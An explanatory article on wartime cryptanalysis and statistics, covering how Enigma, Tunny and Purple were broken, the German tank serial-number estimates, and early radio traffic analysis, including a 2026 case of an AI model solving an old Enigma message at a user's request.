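Naval Enigma was harder to read. From about 1940 its operators chose from eight rotors, which gives 336 possible orders, and in June 1941 Bletchley had only five bombes. Turing had already invented Banburismus, a hand method that used weight of evidence to reduce the number of orders to test. Clerks slid sheets bearing two messages past each other, looking for an alignment at which both senders had used the same stretch of key, which codebreakers call a depth. In a depth, matching plaintext letters give matching ciphertext letters. Letters in two German naval messages matched about once in 17 places, against once in 26 for random text, so each match adds 0.61 bits of evidence for the alignment and each mismatch subtracts 0.03. An overlap of 200 letters with 16 matches scores about 4 bits, which is little help on its own when there are many possible alignments.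 Added together, such scores could show where the right-hand rotor had moved its neighbour. As Codes and Ciphers' *The vulnerabilities of the Enigma machine and how these were exploited* notes, rotors I to V moved their neighbours at different letters, so the position of the movement could identify the rotor. Knowing the right-hand and middle rotors leaves six orders to test instead of 336. The three extra naval rotors were harder to tell apart because they all moved their neighbours at the same two points.

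### Where the knowledge came from

A bombe needed a crib to work on an intercepted message, and good cribs usually came from messages already read. Weather stations opened with *Wetter für die Nacht* ("weather for the night"). One station reported every evening that its beacons had been lit as ordered. Army messages often began with AN ("to") and an X, and ended with the name of an officer. Staff at Bletchley read through many decrypts and kept meticulous records of such phrases. Each success supplied cribs for the next, so a key lost for a few weeks could be hard to recover because the phrases and names changed.

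Bletchley could sometimes work out plaintext it had never seen. From October 1942, a station in Kraków sent weather reports on an SS key that Bletchley called Orange. Each report ended with a sentence giving the next day's times of sunrise and sunset. *The History of Hut 6* explains that the codebreakers calculated these times from the *Nautical Almanac*, which was easier because Kraków's longitude is almost exactly 20 degrees. Their times nearly always agreed with the German ones, so the sentence gave them a crib of about 50 letters that changed every day.

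The same account describes a worse German mistake. Early each morning, concentration camps radioed tables of prisoner numbers to Berlin in a simple code that replaced the ten digits with ten letters. The Germans took those letters from the first five plugboard pairs of the day's Orange key, so anyone who solved the digit code knew half the plugboard. Solving it was usually easy because some figures carried over from one day's table to the next. Knowing half the plugboard reduces the number of possible plugboards by 24 bits, from 151 trillion to 7.6 million. Between May 1942 and January 1943, Bletchley broke Orange on an average of 19 days a month. Then the camps switched to landlines, and over the next seven months the average fell to 7. The codebreakers had the same machines and more experience, so the fall gives some idea of how much they had relied on the prisoner tables.

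Another source of cribs was the re-encodement, a message the Germans sent in more than one cipher. Once Bletchley could read one version, it had a crib for the whole of the other. In 1943 and 1944, some of the few breaks into Orange came from messages also sent in an easier SS key.

Deduction was not enough to read messages in the main naval key, known as Dolphin. By the end of 1939 Turing had worked out how operators concealed their starting positions, but the procedure used secret tables that replaced pairs of letters, and he could not read current messages without them. In October 1940 the Royal Navy cancelled a plan to capture a set. As Copeland recounts, the breakthrough came in March 1941, when a British boarding party took a month's daily keys from the German trawler *Krebs*. Turing's section used these keys to reconstruct the tables. Keys captured from two weather ships covered June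 and July, when Bletchley was reading naval messages within an hour of receiving them.

### An 82-letter message from 10 July 1941

Modern computers can attack Enigma without a crib, but some knowledge of German military habits still helps. *Breaking German Army Ciphers* (Sullivan and Weierud, 2005) describes an attack on more than 500 surviving messages. For each rotor setting, a program tried swapping pairs of letters on the plugboard and kept the swaps that made the output look more like German. The results improved significantly when the program measured this with statistics from real Enigma messages instead of ordinary German text, because operators wrote X for a full stop, Q for CH and numbers as words.

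The method works badly on short or garbled messages. Repeated attempts failed to break one called MVUEH, after the identifying group at its start. Its body has only 82 letters. By Shannon's measure that is plenty, but the handwriting on the surviving forms is faint, and two copies differ in some of the letters.

On 14 September 2026 Carter Leffer asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to try to break any of the unsolved messages on the Crypto Cellar Research website. The model chose MVUEH. Weierud (2026) reviews some of the model's logs in *The MVUEH Break*. The model noticed that SIPVX, a message from the same day as MVUEH, might have a similar plaintext. Alex Shovkoplyas had solved SIPVX in 2017, and its plaintext contained the place name ROSENOW twice in a row. After trying many other approaches, the model used ROSENOWROSENOW as its crib, wrote its own Enigma simulator and software bombe,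 and found the key within two days. In the message, the sender asks for a route of march, gives their location as Rosenow and demands an immediate reply by radio.

It was almost the same message as SIPVX, but the sender had used a completely different key, including a different choice of rotors, which is why the 2017 key had not decrypted it. Weierud suggests that earlier attempts also failed because his project's transcription contained several errors and because the left-hand rotor moved at the 72nd letter. Such movements are rare in a short message, and the 2005 program deliberately ignored them.

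Weierud checked the solution and saw immediately that it was right. The crib accounts for 14 letters, and the other 68 also decrypt to German, which would practically never happen with a wrong key. With the recovered key, the header's KCI decrypts to RWD, the rotor starting position that makes the body readable.

Weierud, who has worked on these messages for more than twenty years, writes that the model did the job "entirely on its own" and that a person would have needed weeks or months. Leffer gave it no hints, and it had to find the connection with SIPVX, deal with doubtful letters and build the tools. But the crib came from Shovkoplyas's solution, which Weierud's project had published along with the ciphertexts. A correctly placed 14-letter crib supplies about 66 bits, almost as many as the whole key contains. A wartime codebreaker would have recognised the method as a re-encodement.

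*Kryptologové jsou v šoku. AI vyřešila zprávy z druhé světové války* (Kurfürst, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 broke a second Enigma message in the same week. Some other messages may never be solved with certainty without a second copy or a related message. In July 2026, Crypto Cellar Research's *Overview of still unbroken 1941 Messages* included one with just 20 letters of ciphertext, slightly less than Enigma's unicity distance.

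## How were cipher machines reconstructed by people who had never seen them?

The bombes at Bletchley Park could test Enigma keys only because their builders already knew how the wires ran inside the rotors. A rotor joins each of 26 contacts on one face to one on the other, so specifying its wiring takes 88 bits, the same as for a scrambled alphabet. In 1932 Enigma had three rotors and a reflector, whose wiring together took 308 bits to specify, compared with 67 for the wartime daily key. Marian Rejewski, a 27-year-old mathematician at the Polish Cipher Bureau, worked out the wiring around the end of that year without having seen a military Enigma.

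### Six letters at the start of each message

In 1932 Enigma operators chose a three-letter starting position for each message and typed it twice, in case of bad radio reception. They all enciphered it from the same rotor position, which was part of the daily key, and sent the six enciphered letters at the start of the message. In every message, the first and fourth letters therefore stood for the same unknown letter, as did the second and fifth, and the third and sixth.

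Suppose a message begins DMQ VBN, where D and V both encipher the same unknown letter. Because Enigma swaps letters in pairs, typing D at the first place would have given the unknown letter, and typing that letter at the fourth place would have given V. The codebreaker can therefore write D→V without knowing the letter that connects them. Two more messages, beginning VON PUY and PUC FMQ, continue the chain to P and then F. *An Application of the Theory of Permutations in Breaking the Enigma Cipher* (Rejewski, 1980) gives the complete chains for one day in brackets, where each letter leads to the next and the last leads back to the first.

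| Places | Chains |
|---|---|
| First to fourth | (DVPFKXGZYO) (EIJMUNQLHT) (BC) (RW) (A) (S) |
| Second to fifth | (BLFQVEOUM) (HJPSWIZRN) (AXT) (CGY) (D) (K) |
| Third to sixth | (ABVIKTJGFCQNY) (DUZREHLXWPSMO) |

Filling in a table like this took 60 to 80 messages. Durand-Richard and Guillot, in *From Poznań to Bletchley Park*, put the average at 74. If the letters are random, that is how many messages it takes for 25 of the 26 to appear in a given position, and the last link then follows by elimination.

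The chains come in pairs of equal length. Rejewski proved that this always happens when one set of 13 swaps follows another, and that each swap joins a letter in one chain to a letter in its partner. Once one swap is known, reading one chain forwards and the other backwards gives the rest of the swaps for that pair. If the machine swapped A with X at the third place, it must also have swapped B with L and V with H.

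That still left 20 possibilities for the first row, 27 for the second and 13 for the third, or 7,020 combinations. *The Polish recovery of the Enigma Rotor wiring* (2005) shows how Rejewski narrowed them to one. The opening SYX SCW occurred five times that day, and he guessed that lazy operators had chosen AAA. This fits the chains, but AAA is impossible for SUG SNF because U is in a chain of nine and A is in a chain of three. Accepting AAA for SYX SCW cuts the 7,020 combinations to 180. SJM SPO must then stand for three letters beginning with A and ending with C, and guessing ABC leaves 20 combinations. Reading two more repeated openings as BBB and KKK leaves one.

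Each guess was a hunch about human nature but was easy to check. Rejewski recounts in *How Polish Mathematicians Deciphered the Enigma* that when a guess was right, many of the day's other openings also turned into sequences such as BBB and CCC, which a wrong guess would hardly have produced. He remarked that the Germans would have been better off not enciphering the three letters at all.

### Making the equations solvable

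Rejewski now had six complete scrambled alphabets, A₁ to A₆, from six consecutive rotor positions. On most days only the right-hand rotor moved during those six keypresses, so he could treat everything behind it as a single fixed reflector, Q. Let S be the plugboard, N the right-hand rotor and P a shift of every letter to the next. A superscript −1 means the same step in reverse. Following the current from left to right gives:

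A₁ = S P N P⁻¹ Q P N⁻¹ P⁻¹ S⁻¹

A₂ = S P² N P⁻² Q P² N⁻¹ P⁻² S⁻¹

The powers of P rise by one each time, up to A₆. A scrambled alphabet made of 13 swaps contains 43 bits, so the six contain 257. The unknowns total only 168 bits: 37 for a plugboard with six pairs, 88 for the rotor and 43 for Q. By this rough count, one day's messages determined the rotor wiring, apart from a few equivalent versions. But in 1980 Rejewski still did not know whether the equations could be solved to find it without further data.

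The further data reached Rejewski on 9 December 1932. Welchman (1986), in *From Polish Bomba to British Bombe*, lists four documents: two sets of instructions and the daily keys for September and October 1932. From the keys, Rejewski knew S for each day. S accounted for only 37 of the 168 bits, but knowing it let him remove the plugboard's effect from both sides.

1. Removing S and the outer shifts turns the six equations into U₁ = N P⁻¹ Q P N⁻¹, U₂ = N P⁻² Q P² N⁻¹ and so on. Each U is the previous one with its letters relabelled, and the relabelling, T = N P N⁻¹, is the same every time.
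2. Relabelling changes which letters are in a chain but not how long the chain is. Every U consists of 13 swaps, so comparing two of them allows 51 trillion different relabellings. Rejewski compared the products U₁U₂ and U₂U₃ instead, whose longer chains left only dozens.
3. He made a second list of candidates from U₂U₃ and U₃U₄. The true T had to be on both lists.
4. T is the alphabetical shift P as it appears through the rotor, so it has to be one chain of 26 letters. Writing the alphabet underneath that chain gives N. There are 26 places to start, but they differ only in how far one face of the rotor is turned against the other.

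Rejewski's first attempt at this failed. The equations above leave out the wiring between the plugboard and the first rotor. His bureau had bought a commercial Enigma, in which this wiring followed the order of the keyboard, QWERTZU, and he assumed that the army's machine was the same. If so, the products should have had chains of equal length, but they didn't, and he couldn't tell why. He suspected that the middle rotor had moved, repeated the work on other days, and lost so much time that the bureau considered dropping Enigma.

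Then Rejewski wondered whether the Germans had wired the letters in alphabetical order. The first test succeeded, and the wiring of the right-hand rotor "began flowing from my pencil". There were 26! possible arrangements, but a German engineer was far more likely to choose alphabetical order than a random one, so the guess had a much better than 1 in 26! chance of being right. Rejewski thought that buying the commercial machine had greatly impeded the work.

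Dilly Knox, the veteran British codebreaker, never made the same guess. When the Poles revealed their results to the British and French in July 1939, his first question was about this wiring, and according to his niece's book he was furious to learn how simple it was. Welchman thought Knox had been close to success and that only the wiring had stopped him. Welchman may have been right, but Knox also lacked the monthly keys.

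Luck helped with the other rotors. The Germans changed the rotor order every quarter, and September and October fall in different quarters, so each month had a different rotor on the right and the same method recovered both. The third rotor and the reflector were then easy to work out. The instructions included a real message with its key and ciphertext (later editions used a fictitious one), which helped settle the remaining details. To check the wiring, Rejewski's colleagues Henryk Zygalski and Jerzy Różycki used it with the bought keys to read two months of intercepted messages.

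### How much the bought papers mattered

The papers came from Hans-Thilo Schmidt, a civilian employee of the German cipher office. According to Durand-Richard and Guillot, he made his first sale in November 1931, when Captain Gustave Bertrand of French intelligence paid him 10,000 marks to photograph documents that included the Enigma manuals. French codebreakers told Bertrand that even with these they could do nothing with the machine, and the British declined to share the cost, but the Poles were enthusiastic. This contrast makes the Poles look slightly better than they should, because the French and British were judging the manuals before the keys that Rejewski used existed.

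Rejewski concluded that the intelligence material was "the decisive factor" in breaking the machine's secrets. He knew that the equations could in theory also be solved without it, by using two days with the same rotor setting but different plugboards. With 105,456 possible settings, the chance of at least one such pair passes 50 percent after about 380 days, if the settings are random. Identical chain lengths would point to possible pairs, though not reliably, and each would need a great deal of calculation. Rejewski doubted that the bureau's director would have paid several people to work so long with no certainty of success. *Factoring for the Plugboard* (Lawrence, 2005) examined whether the method was feasible, and later accounts give its answer as four years for a reasonable chance of success. Schmidt's papers therefore probably saved years of work, and the project might have failed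 without them.

### Tunny, a machine known only from its output

In 1941 British listeners began intercepting a German teleprinter cipher that Bletchley called Tunny. It was produced by a machine, the Lorenz SZ 40, and nobody at Bletchley had a manual, a commercial version or any experience of such ciphers. A teleprinter sends each character as five symbols, each a dot or a cross. The machine generated a stream of key characters and added them to the message symbol by symbol. Two like symbols made a dot, and two unlike symbols made a cross. For example, P (•XX•X) plus O (•••XX) makes C (•XXX•).

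Any character added to itself gives five dots, so adding the two messages of a depth cancels their shared key, as in this invented example:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First message | T | A | N | K |
| Second message | S | H | I | P |
| Key for both | C | R | Z | G |
| First ciphertext | V | D | X | Y |
| Second ciphertext | J | V | Q | N |
| Sum of the two ciphertexts | Y | Q | R | B |

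YQRB is also the sum of TANK and SHIP. A codebreaker who guesses that one message contains TANK adds it to YQRB and gets SHIP, while a wrong guess such as BOAT gives NKDD. Adding TANK to the first ciphertext then gives the key, CRZG. The sum doesn't show which ciphertext contains TANK, and adding TANK to the wrong one gives a false key.

On 30 August 1941, a German operator sent a long message from Vienna to Athens and then sent it again, starting both with the same 12-letter group, HQIBPEXEZMUG. Colonel John Tiltman of Bletchley took this to mean that both messages used the same machine setting. In *The "Tunny" Machine and Its Solution*, Tiltman says the shorter version was 3,976 characters long and the other about 500 longer. If the two had been identical, adding them together would have produced only dots, but they differed in spacing, punctuation, and mistakes that the operator had stopped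 to correct.

Those differences were ideal for separating the two texts. If the shorter version leaves out one space, it runs one character ahead, so each letter recovered from it is also the next letter of the longer version. Adding that letter to the sum gives the next letter of the shorter version, and this continues until the operator's next change. Tiltman separated the two texts in about ten days. When he reached the end of the shorter one, he could tell which text belonged to which ciphertext, which gave him 3,976 characters of pure key.

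Nobody could make sense of it for about three months. Then Bill Tutte, a young member of the research section, got a copy and split it into five streams, one for each of the five symbols in a character. In *FISH and I*, Tutte says he had little faith in his plan but thought it "best to seem busy". The 12-letter groups suggested 12 wheels. Eleven of the letters seemed to have 25 possible values and the last only 23, so he wrote out the first stream in rows of 23 × 25 = 575 symbols and looked for patterns that recurred in the same columns.

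He found few repeats down the columns but many along the diagonals. A pattern that recurs every 574 symbols moves one column to the left in each row of 575, so he tried rows of 574. These lined up the repeats better, and rows of 41, a prime factor of 574, lined them up better still. The first stream was the sum of two wheels, one with 41 positions that moved with every character and one with 43 that sometimes stood still. While the second wheel stood still or passed through a run of identical symbols, the stream copied the first wheel's pattern or its inverse, which is why short patterns kept returning.

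The whole section joined in and found the same arrangement in the other four streams. Five wheels, with 41, 31, 29, 26 and 23 positions, moved with every character. Another five, with 43, 47, 51, 53 and 59 positions, either all moved or all stood still. Two more wheels, with 37 and 61 positions, controlled whether those five moved. The complete machine would repeat only after 1.6 × 10¹⁹ characters, but Tutte did not need to find that repeat because he could detect the pattern of a single wheel, which repeated every 41 symbols.

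Tutte was lucky that 575 is one more than a multiple of 41. If he had missed the diagonals, he would probably have gone on to the fifth stream, where the 23-position wheel fits exactly into rows of 575. He supposed that people would then have credited him with pure analytic reasoning.

Bletchley confirmed the design by reading Tunny messages for the rest of the war. It obtained a machine, a later model, only after Germany surrendered. Much of the reading relied on another of Tutte's ideas. Adding each symbol to its neighbour cancels the effect of any wheel that did not move between them, and doing this to two streams leaves a faint trace of the first two regular wheels. At the right setting, one of 1,271, the symbols might agree 55 percent of the time instead of 50. If the symbols are treated as independent, each adds an average of 0.007 bits of evidence, so it takes about 2,800 characters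 to identify the setting with odds of a thousand to one. Bletchley built the electronic computer Colossus to count the agreements.

### Purple, and the cost of knowing less

Purple, which enciphered Japan's most important diplomatic messages, came into service in early 1939. By September 1940, US Army codebreakers under William Friedman had worked out its design. Welchman credits Frank Rowlett, one of Friedman's assistants, with a major role. The codebreakers had already solved Purple's predecessor, Red, which enciphered six letters of the alphabet separately from the other twenty, and Purple kept that division. The Japanese sent some messages in both ciphers, and some contained diplomatic notes whose text the State Department already had, so the Americans could compare long stretches of plaintext with the ciphertext. In September, Genevieve Grotjan found the repeating pattern that revealed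 how the machine enciphered the twenty letters. The team then built a copy from telephone switches.

Rejewski used the least text. Seventy messages a day gave him 420 useful letters, and he needed only a few days' worth. Tiltman and Tutte started from about 8,400 characters, and the Americans had a year and a half of Purple traffic to search for usable messages. Rejewski also began with the most knowledge, because he had the general plan of the machine and then the plugboard settings. But he could not have built his chains without the doubled letters, no matter what papers Schmidt sold.

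Tutte attributed the breaking of Tunny to two German errors, the long depth and badly chosen patterns on the wheels that sometimes stood still. He thought that either error alone would not have exposed the machine. Early in 1942 another depth yielded about 1,000 characters of key, and his original method failed on it. He attributed the failure to better wheel patterns, although the key was also much shorter. By then Bletchley knew how the machine worked, and Alan Turing soon devised a way to recover the wheel patterns from the key of an ordinary depth, without needing another 4,000 characters.

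## How were German tanks counted from serial numbers?

*A Bayesian treatment of the German tank problem* (Simon, 2023) recounts a 1942 conversation in a Washington restaurant, in which Alan Turing and the American mathematician Andrew Gleason discussed how to estimate the number of taxis in a town from a few licence numbers seen at random. Statisticians now call this the German tank problem, because American analysts in London soon began estimating Germany's tank output from the numbers stamped on its equipment. The textbook problem is much simpler than the one the analysts faced, but it shows how to estimate a total from a few numbers.

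### The largest number plus the average gap

Suppose a factory numbers its tanks from 1 to an unknown total, *N*. The enemy captures *k* of them, each tank being equally likely to be captured, and the largest serial number among the captured tanks is *m*.

Take four tanks numbered 19, 40, 42 and 60. There must be at least 60 tanks, and there are probably more, because it would take some luck to capture the very last one. Below 60, the numbers nobody has seen lie in four gaps: 18 before the first captured tank, then 20, 1 and 17. That makes 56 numbers, or 14 per gap. A fifth gap, of unknown length, lies above 60. Random capture gives no gap a reason to be longer than the others, so the natural guess for the fifth is also 14, and the estimate is 60 + 14 = 74. In general, the *k* visible gaps contain *m* − *k* unseen numbers, so:

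estimate of *N* = *m* + (*m* − *k*)/*k* = *m* + *m*/*k* − 1

Clark, Gonye and Miller (2021) derive the same formula in *Lessons from the German Tank Problem* by starting from the total number of tanks, *N*. They prove that the largest of *k* numbers drawn from 1 to *N* averages *k*(*N* + 1)/(*k* + 1). With four captures from 74 tanks, that average is 60.

The statistician Leo Goodman showed in 1952 that the formula is unbiased, meaning that its average over many random sets of captures is the true total, and that no other unbiased estimate varies less. For four captures from 74 tanks, its typical error, measured by the standard deviation, is about 15. With larger samples, the error is roughly *N*/*k*, so doubling the captures about halves it, whereas halving the error of most averages takes four times the data.

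If the assumptions hold, only *m* and *k* matter, and the 19, 40 and 42 add no information about the total. *The German Tank Problem & Navigating by Scent* (France, 2026) uses a version of the formula to help a drone decide whether it has reached the source of a smell, partly because the drone needs to store only its strongest reading and the number of readings it has taken.

Goodman also tried the method on the furniture in his division at the University of Chicago. *Bayesian Estimation of the Size of a Population* (Höhle and Held, 2006) reports that the highest number on 31 randomly chosen pieces was 2,787, which gives an estimate of 2,876. Records showed that the true number was 2,885. An error of only 9 was lucky, since the typical error for such a sample is about 90.

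### The Bayesian answer

A Bayesian gives a probability to every possible total. The simplest starting point is a flat prior, which treats all totals as equally likely before the capture. The likelihood of capturing these particular four tanks is one divided by the number of possible sets of four, and it falls roughly as the fourth power of *N*. A total of 120 is therefore about 17 times less probable than a total of 60. Höhle and Held's formulas for the resulting distribution are:

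mean = (*m* − 1)(*k* − 1)/(*k* − 2)

variance = (*k* − 1)(*m* − 1)(*m* − *k* + 1) / ((*k* − 2)²(*k* − 3))

For the four tanks, the mean is 88.5 and the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is about 50. The earlier answers were 74 and 15.

Goodman's formula is designed to be right on average over many captures from the same fixed total, whereas the Bayesian calculation averages over all the totals that could have produced the one capture observed. The total can't be below 60, but it could be much larger. There is about a 12 percent chance of more than 120 tanks and a 2.5 percent chance of more than 200, and these large totals raise the mean. The median, which splits the probability in half, doesn't depend on how large the highest totals are. It is 75, almost the same as Goodman's estimate.

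With fewer tanks the tail gets heavier. If the largest number is always 60, the answers are:

| Tanks captured | *m* + *m*/*k* − 1 | Bayesian median | Bayesian mean | Bayesian standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 119 | none | none | none |
| 2 | 89 | 118 | infinite | infinite |
| 3 | 79 | 84 | 118 | infinite |
| 4 | 74 | 75 | 88.5 | 50 |

With one tank, numbered 60, the likelihood falls only as 1/*N*. The sum 1/60 + 1/61 + 1/62 and so on grows without limit, so probabilities in those proportions cannot add up to one, and the flat prior gives no answer. Goodman's formula gives 119, but its typical error is more than half the true total. A Bayesian could rule out totals above some ceiling, but the ceiling would then largely determine the result. The median is about 245 if the ceiling is 1,000 and about 2,450 if it is 100,000.

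Capturing two more tanks makes the assumed upper limit on the total matter much less. In one of Simon's examples, the captured tanks are numbered 3, 14 and 15. Doubling the limit from 35 to 70 raises the median estimate only from 19 to 20, which was the true total.

### A skipped block

The formula assumes that the factory uses every number. Suppose it stops making its first model at tank 45 and starts the second at number 101. The 60th tank off the line is then number 115. An enemy who captures the same four tanks as before now reads 19, 40, 42 and 115, and the formula gives 143 instead of 74. The estimate rises by 69, though the factory skipped only 55 numbers, because the skip also increases the average gap between the captured numbers.

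Capturing more tanks doesn't fix this, because the estimate approaches the last serial number the factory used, which is still 55 too high. The enemy has to discover the skip and subtract it.

A series that doesn't start at 1 causes a similar problem. If the starting number is unknown, Clark and colleagues estimate the total as *s*(1 + 2/(*k* − 1)) − 1, where *s* is the difference between the largest and smallest captured numbers. This gives 67 for the original four tanks.

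### Tyres, then tanks

German numbering had both problems. The Economic Warfare Division of the American Embassy in London began studying it in early 1943. Ruggles and Brodie (1947) describe the work in *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II*.

The work began with markings from about 2,000 tyres, which the British had collected from crashed aircraft and supply dumps in North Africa. Each tyre had its maker's name, a serial number and two letters giving the month and year in code. The makers used codes to hide a tyre's age from customers, but many of the codes were simple. Dunlop used the letters of DUNLOP ARBEIT in reverse for the months, with T for January, I for February and so on.

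Continental, the largest firm, marked the months with the letters of BRAUNSCHWEIG, a city where it had offices. Sorting its tyres by serial number put those letters in a scrambled order. The analysts at first thought this order unrealistic because the firm's own staff would have needed a code book. With more tyres, they found that the gaps between one month's serial numbers and the next month's were similar to those within a month, so the numbering was continuous and the scrambled order was correct.

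Aircraft tyres were also overrepresented, making up almost 60 percent of the sample but only 15 percent of production, so the analysts had to treat them separately. They estimated production in early 1943 at 175,500 tyres a month. German records give an average of 186,100 for that year, while other Allied methods had produced figures between 900,000 and 1.2 million.

The analysts had about 1,200 tank chassis numbers. Most came from captured paperwork, such as tank log books, unit lists and repair records, and only a few came from captured tanks. Each type of tank had its own range of numbers, which some central authority had divided into bands for the manufacturers. Within a band, two models never shared a block of 100, so when a manufacturer changed models, any numbers left in the block went unused.

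The analysts detected unused serial numbers by looking at the last two digits. If the factories had used every number in each block of 100, a quarter of the serial numbers would have fallen in each quarter of the block. Among Mark II tanks, 42 percent fell in the first quarter and only 10 percent in the last. If the first quarter was always full, the factories were using only about 60 of every 100 numbers for the Mark II, compared with roughly 85 for the Mark IV. Engine numbers provided a separate check on the totals.

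The analysts also wanted to know which factory made what. After 1940 the makers replaced their names with three-letter codes, but many kept the same style of nameplate, which helped the analysts identify them. Krupp's Magdeburg works filed its name off the old plates and stamped "bqo" on them. The army inspectors at each factory also kept using their old numbered stamps, which let the analysts identify other makers.

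The first tank report put total German production at no more than 14,000, when the accepted Allied figure was about 40,000. Monthly rates required dates as well as serial numbers. The chassis showed only the year, but many components had a month. Ruggles and Brodie compare three months with the combined view of British and American intelligence and with the records of Albert Speer's armaments ministry:

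| Month | German records | Serial numbers | Conventional intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 122 | 169 | 1,000 |
| June 1941 | 271 | 244 | 1,550 |
| August 1942 | 342 | 327 | 1,550 |
| Average of the three | 245 | 247 | 1,367 |

The conventional figures were four to eight times too high. They date from August 1942, before the analysts started, so the comparison slightly favours the serial numbers, but a gap of a few months can hardly explain errors that large.

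### How the story improved

Popular accounts make the count seem easier and more exact than it was. According to Scientific American's *How math helped the Allies win World War II*, the Allies used "precisely this method" of adding the average gap to the largest serial number, and got the monthly figures above. That can't be right for the chassis numbers, because their sequence skipped many numbers, and the formula gives a running total rather than a monthly rate.

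Davies (2006), in *How a statistical formula won the war*, a newspaper column quoted by H3 Maths (2013), gives an even closer estimate of 246 tanks a month from June 1940 to September 1942, against a true figure of 245 and an intelligence estimate of about 1,400. These figures are almost certainly averages of the three months in the table. The serial-number estimates for those months were 47 too high, 27 too low and 15 too low, so the errors nearly cancel. The June 1940 estimate was 39 percent too high, which is still far more accurate than the intelligence estimate of 1,000 but much less accurate than the averages suggest.

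Gearbox numbers were closer to the textbook problem. Each type of tank used gearboxes numbered in one or two unbroken series, so the analysts needed far fewer examples and only had to allow for replacement gearboxes. They could update their figures from one or two new tanks. By January 1945 they knew how many Mark V tanks, or Panthers, Germany had made in November.

The analysts already knew the series, and the dates on a new tank's other parts showed roughly when it was built, so its gearbox number was close to a direct reading of output up to then. This doesn't contradict the earlier table, where the estimate from one tank is hopeless, because the table treats that tank as a random draw from an unknown total.

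### Two Panthers and their wheels

The 1947 paper describes adding the average gap to the largest number only once, and the objects being counted were moulds for wheel tyres. Shortly before the Normandy landings, Allied intelligence heard rumours of large-scale Panther production. The British had two Panthers, one supplied by the Soviet Union and one from Italy. (The paper says Sicily, but dates the tank to February 1944, six months after the fighting there ended.)

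Each mould pressed its own number into the rubber. All the wheel tyres on the Soviet-supplied tank came from one plant and had mould numbers from 1 to 9, with each number appearing at least three times, so that plant evidently had nine moulds. The other tank's tyres came from three firms. For one of these, the analysts had about 20 tyres with a highest number of 77 and an average gap of about 3, and they estimated 80 moulds. They put the odds at 13 in 14 that this estimate was less than 10 percent too low. Those odds are correct, because if there had been 88 moulds, 20 random tyres would all have been numbered 77 or below about once in 14 times.

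The analysts needed outside knowledge to estimate tank production from the number of wheel moulds. British manufacturers told them how many wheels a mould could produce, and they subtracted a share for replacements. They also compared the number of moulds for each of three other types of tank with their own serial-number estimate of that type's production. Both methods gave similar answers. Assuming that the factories were assembling tanks as fast as they could get wheels, the analysts estimated that production had reached 270 Panthers a month by February 1944. German records later showed 276. The records are a good independent check, but the uncertainty about the moulds alone means that the method could not be relied on to come within 2 percent.

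### Wrong counts

The same kind of condition did not hold for the V-1 flying bomb. Its final assembly numbers were too complicated to use, so the analysts counted components and estimated 18,000 bombs for June and July 1944. The real figure was probably no more than 6,000. The component count was right, but a shortage of sheet metal had held up assembly.

The first estimate of V-2 rocket production was a minimum of 670, when Germany had made 1,900. It was too low because the early test rockets had a separate series of numbers and never landed in England or Belgium. The later estimates, based on at most 25 rockets, were all within 17 percent of the true figures, and two were exactly right.

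The worst tank-related errors came from poor sampling. Estimates for assault guns, which used tank chassis, were 71 percent too low for 1942 and 62 percent too low for 1943. Collectors in the field had neglected these vehicles, and one collector was known as "Panther-happy". Separate estimates made at the time, based on the guns themselves, were about right, but the analysts didn't adopt them.

Ruggles and Brodie could not have mentioned Enigma in 1947, because the Allies' success against it was still secret. A blog post, *Economic Intelligence*, raises the possibility that decrypted messages lay behind some of the figures, but offers no evidence. The mistakes in the estimates count against this. An analyst who had read the true V-1 figures would be unlikely to produce an estimate three times as high, and if decrypts had revealed Germany's tank output, British and American intelligence would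 not still have put it at 1,550 tanks a month in August 1942.

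## What can be learned from who communicates with whom?

Traffic analysis is inference from the features of a radio message without reading its text, much as analysts counted German tanks from numbers stamped on the outside of equipment. These features include the sender and recipient, which are usually given in code, and the message's serial number, time, length and frequency. Traffic analysis located an estimated 50 to 60 percent of the German divisions and other formations on the British front in 1917 and 1918, according to Station HYPO's *The History of Traffic Analysis* (2022).

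### Drawing the network

A military radio network has to follow the chain of command, because a headquarters needs to reach the units below it. A list of which stations call which therefore shows roughly how an army is organized. Callimahos gives a small example in *Introduction to Traffic Analysis*, a US National Security Agency (NSA) primer. Each station uses a call sign, a short group of letters or digits. An eavesdropper notices that UXA seems to control a group of stations that includes TVI, and that ZYH seems to control a separate group. The eavesdropper then finds that TVI and ZYH transmit on the same frequency.

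If every station has its own frequency, TVI and ZYH are the same station, using one name with its superior and another with its subordinates. Serial numbers offer a way to test this. If TVI sends messages 14, 15 and 18 while ZYH sends 16, 17 and 19, one clerk is probably numbering both. The two groups then join into a single hierarchy with three levels. Repeating this across a whole network gives an order of battle, a list of the enemy's units, their commanders and, with luck, their positions. A jump in the number of messages, or a unit reporting to a new headquarters, may mean that an operation is coming.

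Direction finding locates transmitters. A receiver measures the bearing from which a signal arrives, and bearings from two separate places cross at the transmitter. A one-degree error in a bearing becomes a 17-mile error at a distance of 1,000 miles, and the bearings taken by Americans who listened to Japanese naval exercises from a ship in 1927 were routinely ten degrees out.

Armies change their call signs to hide who is communicating with whom, but every Morse operator has a "fist", a personal rhythm on the key that a trained listener can recognise. Welchman recalls that experienced British listeners could follow individual German operators even when their transmitters had drifted off frequency.

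Welchman began working on Enigma in September 1939, when Dilly Knox sent him to another building to study call signs and discriminants, the groups in a message's heading that showed which key it used. He had masses of unreadable messages and a few decoded ones. As he studied them, he began to picture the call signs as commanders who needed to reach one another, and the keys as separate chains of command.

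Bletchley's intercept stations sent each message's heading and first six letters ahead by teleprinter, and the full text usually followed by motorcycle. The codebreakers could plan their attack from the headings and ask for the messages they needed. SS messages were easy to sort because most SS call signs never changed. *The History of Hut 6* notes that, as a result, there was no trouble finding the messages with known cribs.

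### The Japanese fleet in 1933

The US Navy carried out the best-documented early test. It had been reading Japanese fleet messages with a secretly photographed codebook until Japan replaced the code at the end of 1930. Lieutenant Joseph Wenger reasoned that an enemy would also change its codes on the first day of a war, when information mattered most, but could not as quickly replace its communications system, which takes years to build. He used Japan's 1933 fleet exercises to find out how much he could learn from the system alone.

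*The Origination and Evolution of Radio Traffic Analysis*, an NSA history, describes how Wenger's 36 men identified radio networks. They listened from a ship, Guam, the Philippines and Beijing, and logged the time, stations, serial number and address of every transmission. They also kept a card for each call sign, showing which others it contacted, how often and on what frequencies. Sorting the cards by radio frequency revealed the networks.

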